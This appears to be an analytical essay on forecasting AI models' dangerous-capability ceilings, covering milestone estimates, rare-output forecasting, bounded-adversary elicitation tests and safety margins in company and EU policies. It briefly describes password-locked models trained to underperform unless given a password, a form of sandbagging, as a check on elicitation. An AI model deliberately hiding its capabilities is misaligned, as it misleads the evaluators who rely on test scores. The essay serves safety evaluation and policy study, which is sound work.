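P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

If an agent passes each of four milestones 30% of the time, its estimated success rate on the full task is 0.8%. An evaluator who tested only complete runs would see about one success in 123.

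Højmark and colleagues compared these estimates with the real success rates of agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly on GAIA questions. They used 100 complete runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. When a run counted as a success only if the agent completed every milestone in the prescribed order, the real rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on just one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside on seven of ten tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated the real rate because the agents had found routes that the evaluators had not laid out. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks that suited the method, with each step depending on the last, so the error is probably larger on messier work.

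In the second method, expert best-of-N, the model writes N possible outputs at each step, the evaluator ranks them by how likely the model was to produce them, and an expert picks the first one that makes progress. Choosing the output at rank i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, and the estimated probability of success without the expert is the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the steps. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were too low on every task and bore little relation to the real success rates. Much of this is due to the formula, which gives a factor of one half even when the expert takes the top-ranked output. If a model would have done ten steps perfectly by itself, the expert would choose rank 1 ten times and the estimate would be 1 in 1,024.

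Expert help may be more useful for estimating a ceiling if the evaluator records whether the model finishes the task with help, without converting the result into an estimate of unaided success. The expert then stands in for a better planner or rater than any current scaffold has. If the model still fails, the evaluator has found a step at which none of the model's proposals were good enough. If it succeeds, a later scaffold might get the same result, although the expert may have contributed knowledge that no scaffold would have. This use assumes that later scaffolds will mainly choose better among the model's own proposals, but a new tool could supply a step that the model never proposed. Højmark and colleagues compared their estimates with the same agents' unaided results, so their experiment did not test whether assisted results predict what later scaffolds achieve.

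Sometimes the agent fails every test at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such a record implies about an attacker who can keep trying. Its example comes from Phuong and colleagues, who gave Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten unguided runs at each milestone. The result depends heavily on whether a failed attempt erases the agent's progress. In the table, an attempt is one try at one milestone.

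| | A failure sends the agent back to the start | The agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts for which the record keeps the risk below 1%, with 97.5% confidence | 185 | 10 |
| Chance of finishing within 100 attempts if the agent really passes each milestone 8.8% of the time | 0.5% | 98% |
| Failed test runs needed to keep the risk below 0.01% for a million attempts | about 1,200 | about 16 million |

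The second row shows why the difference is so large. An agent with an 8.8% success rate would fail all 40 tests about 2.5% of the time, so 40 failures aren't enough to rule out that rate at 97.5% confidence. With saved progress, that agent would almost certainly finish within 100 attempts.

The scaffold partly determines which column applies. If the target allows retries, a scaffold that saves its state after every milestone can move a task from the left column to the right without any change to the weights. The calculation also assumes that, in real use, the success rate at each milestone never exceeds the rate in the tests, whatever has happened before and whatever state the scaffold is in. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests do not check this assumption, and they also exclude routes that skip a milestone. The method went wrong on such routes in the experiments of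 Højmark and colleagues.

### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

A model may give a harmful answer so rarely that a few hundred test queries never produce one, while millions of real queries do. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test query produces the harmful output, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many answers. They then extrapolate to larger numbers of queries by fitting a line to the ten highest values, using a result from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. In the fit, the negative logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

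Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the output, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The tenfold increase in queries multiplied the exponent by two thirds. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the next exponents are about -2.7 and -1.8, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

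Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured the probability that each query would produce a fixed answer. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses concerned tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was under two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which would make a model look safer than it is. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead. The forecasts were right three times in four about whether the worst query would succeed more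 than half the time.

This forecasting method is the best tested, because Jones and colleagues could compare each forecast with results from a much larger set of queries. But they assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Their misuse tests also depended largely on whether the model's refusals held, and a model can give a harmful answer in one reply without being able to carry out a long task.

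An evaluator could apply the same mathematics to scaffolds, though Jones and colleagues did not. They could generate several hundred scaffolds, measure the success rate with each, and forecast the highest success rate among 100,000. The forecast would hold only if later scaffolds came from the same process. But engineers build on the best existing scaffold and add tools that were not available when the evaluator drew the sample, so the forecast would probably be too low.

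### Giving an adversary a fixed budget

In a bounded-adversary test, the evaluator decides how much computing an attacker could use and measures how far an agent improves within that budget. The evaluator starts with a model, a scaffold and a set of practice tasks, then plots performance against computing used for each way of improving the agent. The highest point within the budget is the estimated ceiling.

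Wei and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on 36 InterCode-CTF tasks kept separate from the practice tasks. The starting agent solved 58% of them on a single attempt. Eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36, raised the success rate to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. The adversary could improve the agent in five ways, including further training, but the largest gain came from a method that leaves the weights fixed. Improvements were largest where the attacker could try repeatedly. Wei and colleagues recommend separately assessing situations where a failed attempt changes the target, since the attacker may then get only one try.

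The test is cheap. The attacker in the inability argument has $1,000, about 28 times what Wei and colleagues spent. Their figure is a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve, because they allowed no human expertise, stronger model or web access. They excluded these because outside knowledge would have made it unclear how much the model itself contributed, and they say that real adversaries could use more advanced methods. The test also has only 36 tasks, so each one changes the score by almost three percentage points.

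Using the result as a ceiling assumes that attackers will improve the agent alone, with methods like those the evaluator tried. Automated scaffold search has probably weakened this assumption since 2025, because the same money now buys a better search. Anyone could check this by repeating the test on the same public Qwen weights with 2026 search tools and the same $36 budget.

### Checking forecasts against what happened later

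In its guidelines, METR asks for two checks after an evaluation. Another team should try to improve the model's performance significantly, and evaluators should later compare the agent's measured performance with the projected figure. No study described here made the second comparison with scaffolds that appeared after its forecast. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts against more queries, and Højmark and colleagues tested estimates against complete runs of the same agents. Both tests show how well a method extrapolates within one set-up.

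A proper back-test would take an unchanged model from, say, 2024. One team would use only that year's scaffolds and results to forecast the best success rate anyone could reach with the model two years later. Another team would then run the model in the best scaffolds of 2026, on new tasks of the same difficulty, so that neither the model nor the scaffolds could already contain the answers. Open-weight models suit this best. The forecast should be a range, such as a 95% chance that the best success rate stays below 40%.

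A developer would need many back-tests before trusting such ranges. A method whose 95% limits actually failed 15% of the time would still have two or fewer failures in 20 independent tests about 40% of the time. Real tests would not be independent, because a single invention can raise the scores of many models at once. Forecasts for 20 models over the same two years could all hold or nearly all fail, depending on whether an invention like compaction arrived.

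A quicker way to check an elicitation procedure is to test it on a password-locked model, which is trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. An evaluator who does not know the password applies the full procedure, and the result should match the model's unlocked performance. METR suggests this check but does not require it. The check can show whether a procedure finds capability that was already present on release day, but not how much a future scaffold or tool will add.

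## Safety margins in company policies and regulation

A developer that cannot confidently forecast later gains in a model's capabilities can still allow for them by setting a limit below the danger threshold and releasing the model only if it scores under that limit. The gap between the two must cover any capability the test missed, plus any gains outsiders add before the developer tests again.

Suppose the danger threshold is 20%, a test underestimates a model by 7 points, and new scaffolds and tools add 2 points a month. A developer that retests every three months needs a margin of 13 points, so the highest passing score is 7%. If it retests every six months, it needs 19 points, and the highest passing score falls to 1%. A model that scores 5% would pass on the first schedule but fail on the second. If each retest also takes a month to finish, the six-month schedule needs 21 points, and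 no score is low enough to pass. The margin and the interval between tests therefore depend on each other, but companies have mostly published an interval and left the margin to judgement.

### Anthropic's 4x and six-month rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed this threshold needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which give stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic could keep a model on the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only if it showed that the model was far enough below the thresholds.

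Anthropic first did a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model qualified if its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had increased at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation methods, including better prompts and scaffolds, had accumulated. Anthropic counted these methods in calendar time because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the executive in charge of the policy could still order it.

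Both numbers determine when Anthropic has to test a model again. They do not set how far below a threshold the model must be, so the 4x rule does not mean that a model could gain a factor of four and still be safe.

The standard for the full test includes the tolerance, meaning the amount of later gain that a claim has to survive. Anthropic asked whether the model was unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It defined "widely accessible" techniques as those available to a moderately resourced group, without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. The claim therefore has to survive ordinary progress in public scaffolds, but not unexpected inventions. Anthropic did not define "surprising", so when a new scaffold doubles a model's success rate, people will probably disagree about whether anyone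 should have expected it.

Anthropic also left a safety margin in case someone modified the model through its fine-tuning products or stole it "in the months following testing", and acknowledged that such effects are very hard to estimate. A few months is a sensible period for a model that Anthropic hosts and will test again, but it is too short for a stolen one, because the thief keeps the weights indefinitely.

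The full test also had to include informal forecasts of how much elicitation would improve by the next round, and how the model would then score on the same tasks. Anthropic called these open research questions and hoped to make the forecasts good enough to rely on. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, included a safety margin. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, and kept a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 it dropped the buffer and doubled the time between tests. It said that the science of evaluations was too immature to predict "the precise buffer" with confidence, and that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.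 A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* suspects that the old schedule also caused a recent round of tests to finish three days late.

The post accepted a six-month interval between tests for the time being, but argued that this would become uncomfortable as models approached dangerous levels, and that developers should then test the final model before release. It also objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a test was due. If Anthropic checked every two months, it might check 5.5 months after the last test, find none due, and not check again until 7.5 months. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did commit the company to a full test at least every six months.

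### What version 3 put in their place

Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the 4x and six-month rules appear only in the list of past changes. No revision since February removed them, so the rewrite must have.

| | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
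| Compute trigger | every 4x | every 4x | none |
| Time trigger | every 3 months | 6 months of accumulated methods | a published report every 3 to 6 months |
| Stated buffer | 6x | none | none |
| Required finding | model below the threshold tests | thresholds out of reach "absent surprising advances" | an account of the overall risk and why the benefits justify it |

The Risk Reports in the last column cover every publicly deployed model. They describe the evidence about what each model can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic also publishes an analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. For some models in internal use, it publishes one within 30 days of finding that they pose significantly greater risks.

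Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy keeps the time interval from version 2.2 and shortens it somewhat, but changes what Anthropic must do at the end of it. Version 2.2 required a test, with a standard to meet and a consequence for failing. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to report its evidence, but not to rerun old tests in new scaffolds. Between reports, it requires analysis only when Anthropic releases a new model. If someone builds a scaffold that makes an existing public model far more capable, Anthropic can wait for the next regular report, up to six months away.

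Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite by saying that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

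Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives one reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down unilaterally. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. A wide margin makes this pressure worse, because the requirement to pause or slow down takes effect while a model is still some way below the threshold.

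Neither explanation mentions the 4x or six-month rule. Anthropic most likely removed them because they set when it had to compare a model with a threshold, and crossing a threshold no longer requires a fixed list of safeguards before Anthropic can continue. Anthropic now promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do, so being slightly above or below that threshold no longer changes the safeguards a model needs.

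Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept much of this reasoning. They were at first negative about the change but became more positive, partly because the reports also cover some internal models. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They add that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The company requires outside review only if a report covers a model that crosses a very high threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that readers need. In April 2026 Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy, request a review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher, and counts the promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among the many commitments that Anthropic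 abandoned.

A margin can also change because the threshold moves. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model reached the second biology threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May 2026, the model must be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists that such a team would otherwise need to recruit, but the damage only has to be comparable to COVID-19. The new threshold arguably requires more skill but less harm. A developer that reports a model's distance to a threshold would have to recalculate it after such a change, even if the model stayed the same.

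### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

Other companies' policies have also moved from fixed numbers to judgement. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. In the December 2023 draft of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI planned to test at every doubling of effective compute during training. The April 2025 revision has no such interval. Instead, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds keep improving. It commits to following new elicitation techniques and reassessing its tests when needed. The framework also covers new agent systems that substantially advance capability, so a scaffold that OpenAI itself releases can require a new assessment.

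Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a target of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 revisions replaced these figures with regular testing. The company sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level, and it can lower the threshold or test more often if fast progress makes the buffer between the two look too small. It does not publish the size of this buffer. In its tests, it tries to give each model the scaffolding that people are likely to build around it.

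The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, from July 2025, comes closest to stating what a safety margin is for. Companies that sign it must include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, under-elicitation and safeguards that fail. The first two are the gaps between a test score and what a model eventually does. The Code gives no number for either. It requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Anthropic previously used a six-month interval as a trigger for testing, but dropped it.

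### Are 4x and six months large enough?

Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements are equivalent to tripling effective compute each year. This estimate allows its old numbers to be compared with the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues calculated for individual enhancements.

| Quantity | Factor in training compute |
|---|---|
| Increase that triggered a full test | 4 |
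| Three months of enhancements at 3x a year | 1.3 |
| Six months of enhancements at 3x a year | 1.7 |
| Most that could build up between tests in version 1 | 5.3 |
| Buffer in version 1 | 6 |
| Most that could build up between tests in version 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, newer models | 1.2 to 2 |
| Process-based training of a verifier | about 8 |
| LATS agent, in programming | over 10 |
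| Verifier that rates 100 answers | over 26 |

The fourth and sixth rows describe a model that has just under four times the effective compute of the last one tested, at the end of the time interval. The two triggers together allowed growth of about 5.3 times in version 1, which is within the sixfold buffer, and 6.9 times in version 2.2, which exceeds it. By Anthropic's later estimate, the company would have needed a larger buffer when it lengthened the interval, but it removed the buffer instead. The calculation assumes that all these factors simply multiply, and the figure of 3 is uncertain, so the difference between 6 and 6.9 is suggestive at best.

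A single enhancement can be worth much more than six months of average progress. If average progress is 3x a year, a gain of 5 amounts to almost 18 months and a gain of 20 to nearly three years. Most enhancements in the survey had gains above 5. A calendar rule works well if gains arrive steadily, but if a large one arrives a month after a test, the developer may not test again for another five months.

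This comparison overstates the danger for a fixed set of weights, because many of the enhancements in the survey change the weights or use far more compute per answer. The estimates also date from 2023 or earlier, when models were trained much less in reasoning and tool use. METR's null result of February 2026 and the signs of convergence AISI found suggest that recent models benefit less from elaborate scaffolds on software tasks. Six months may therefore be a comfortable interval for software. Whether it is long enough is harder to judge in fields where fewer people build scaffolds, because the first serious attempt could bring a large jump in capability.

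Outsiders exceeded some published scores within two or three months, before a six-month trigger would have prompted a retest. But the original tests had under-elicited the models, so the developers needed better elicitation rather than more frequent testing with the same crude set-ups.

A larger token budget can raise a model's success rate without extra training or new techniques, but it sets off neither trigger. Anthropic required the full test to use resources comparable to a realistic attacker's, so the budget had to be right at that stage. If it was too small, a later trigger would correct it only by chance.

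The two triggers were also less independent than they look. Anthropic estimated that effective compute at the frontier, excluding post-training enhancements, had grown about 12-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes just under seven months. A company that kept training larger models at that rate would have met both conditions at about the same time, so in practice the policy was close to a single rule of testing twice a year.

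### Distance as a defence

A safety margin can make up for a poor test if the model is far enough from dangerous capabilities. Anthropic relied on this in 2024. In its report on Claude 3, the company said that it had probably "substantially under-elicited" the model, and that better prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning could improve it considerably. It later added that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N or step-by-step reasoning, but still described the risk of substantial under-elicitation as low. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disputed that description. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that significant under-elicitation had occurred, but that the thresholds were far enough away that crossing them was unlikely even with better elicitation. The post's author agreed with that narrower claim.

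The argument is sound if the developer can measure the distance separately from the under-elicited tests. Otherwise the same mistake that lowers the score also makes the distance look larger. Anthropic's test of autonomy shows how much the details can matter. Its "red line", the dangerous level, was success on half of a class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Its "yellow line", the lower score beyond which the company could no longer rule out the red line, was success on half of five such tasks. A commenter pointed out that this leaves little room if the five tasks are typical of the class, because a model that can do half of all such tasks could easily fail at least three of the five by chance. With one attempt per task, that would happen half the time.

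The real margin came from Anthropic's scoring rule, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. A model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts at a typical task would pass it about half the time. This made the yellow line much easier to reach than it seemed, and so made the test more cautious. The extra attempts help little against a scaffold failure that affects all ten in the same way, such as a history that overflows the context window.

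Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also used an easier task as a margin. To rule out that a model could automate AI research, Anthropic accepted evidence that it could not yet do a wide range of software tasks of two to eight hours. But the length of task a model can do depends on its budget. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger budget lengthened one recent model's 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. If software tasks behaved similarly, such a model would fall well below the two-to-eight-hour range when tested with the smaller budget, but within it when tested with the larger one.

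Safety margins also run out as models improve. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low.

### When a developer "cannot rule out" a capability

Anthropic could make that decision without finding that any model had crossed the threshold. Version 2.2 allowed for a substantial period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction. More than nine months after the decision, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

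A developer that says it cannot rule out a capability and adds the required safeguards no longer needs a safety margin at that threshold, because the safeguards are already in place if later scaffolds make the model more dangerous. The developer may have spent money and refused legitimate requests unnecessarily, but it hasn't relied on a forecast of later gains. This approach depends on the safeguards continuing to work, and better scaffolds could also help people get around them.

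The same problem then arises at the next threshold. Under version 2.2, a company that adopted the ASL-3 safeguards had to check at the same time that the model did not need ASL-4, which was again a claim about what the model could not do. The November 2026 claims about GPT-6.2 Sol and Mythos 5.2 follow this pattern. OpenAI already treats Sol as High in other areas, and Anthropic already applies its ASL-3 protections, so each company needs a margin for its claim about the lowest threshold it says its model has not yet crossed.

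OpenAI's statement that Sol "does not reach the High threshold" for self-improvement specifies no period or class of scaffolds, so read literally, it describes the model on the day of the test. The phrase in version 2.2 was vague about surprises, but it specified which techniques counted and applied roughly until the next full test. Anthropic fixed no cutoff in advance for its judgement about Mythos 5.2, so an outsider cannot tell whether a top feasibility score of 3 out of 10 leaves a wide or narrow margin.

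The margin a claim needs also depends on what the developer would do differently if the claim were false. At the second biology threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying threats and advise policymakers. Those steps are far less demanding than a pause, so it could take them early. Its much stricter recommendations for the whole industry call for developers to make misuse and theft difficult even for well-resourced attackers. That would take far longer to prepare, so a developer that meant to meet them would need a margin wide enough to cover the preparation.

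### Retesting, expiry dates and staged access

A developer can replace some of the margin with a commitment to re-test the model by a set date. In the opening example, the model measured at 5% could really reach 12%, which is 8 points below the threshold. If later improvements add 2 points a month, the claim that the model is below the threshold holds for four months, and the developer could publish that expiry date with the claim. If the rate could be anywhere from 1 to 4 points a month, the claim holds for two to eight months, and a cautious developer would publish the earlier date. An expiry date depends on the same guess about the rate of gain as a margin does, but readers can see when the claim stops being reliable.

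Someone then has to retest the old model, but a company has little commercial reason to do so once it sells a better one. Version 2.2 provided for checks on existing models "as needed", which left the decision to Anthropic. Retesting is cheap for some capabilities. Repeating a thousand of AISI's cyber runs in a new scaffold, for example, would cost about $10,000. In biology, a laboratory trial can take longer than the interval between models, so nobody can repeat it every time a better scaffold appears.

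A developer could also retest in response to events instead of dates. For example, it might track public scaffolds and rerun its tests whenever one raises a comparable model's score by half of the remaining margin. This would catch a sudden gain that arrives just after a scheduled test. Public rankings miss agents that people build in private, however, so this trigger works best alongside fixed test dates. A developer that hosts its model can also monitor customers' agents for unexpected success on related tasks.

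Staged access limits who can increase a model's capabilities after its initial release. For models with advanced cyber skills, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed tiered access and phased release among the measures the company might consider. If a few hundred vetted organisations get the model first, they can spend several months building scaffolds around it, and the developer can measure how much performance rises before wider release. This first group may be too small or too well behaved to find what attackers would find, but the developer would at least have a measured rate of gain instead of an assumed one.

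All of these substitutes require the developer to be able to act when a test shows that the model has crossed the danger threshold. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not put adequate interim safeguards in place, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. A developer that has published its weights can still retest every month and learn when the model crosses the threshold, but it cannot withdraw the copies other people hold. Its margin therefore has to cover every later gain for as long as people use the model. In the example, gains of 2 points a month would add 48 points in two years, more than twice the distance from zero to the threshold, so no score at release could support the claim.
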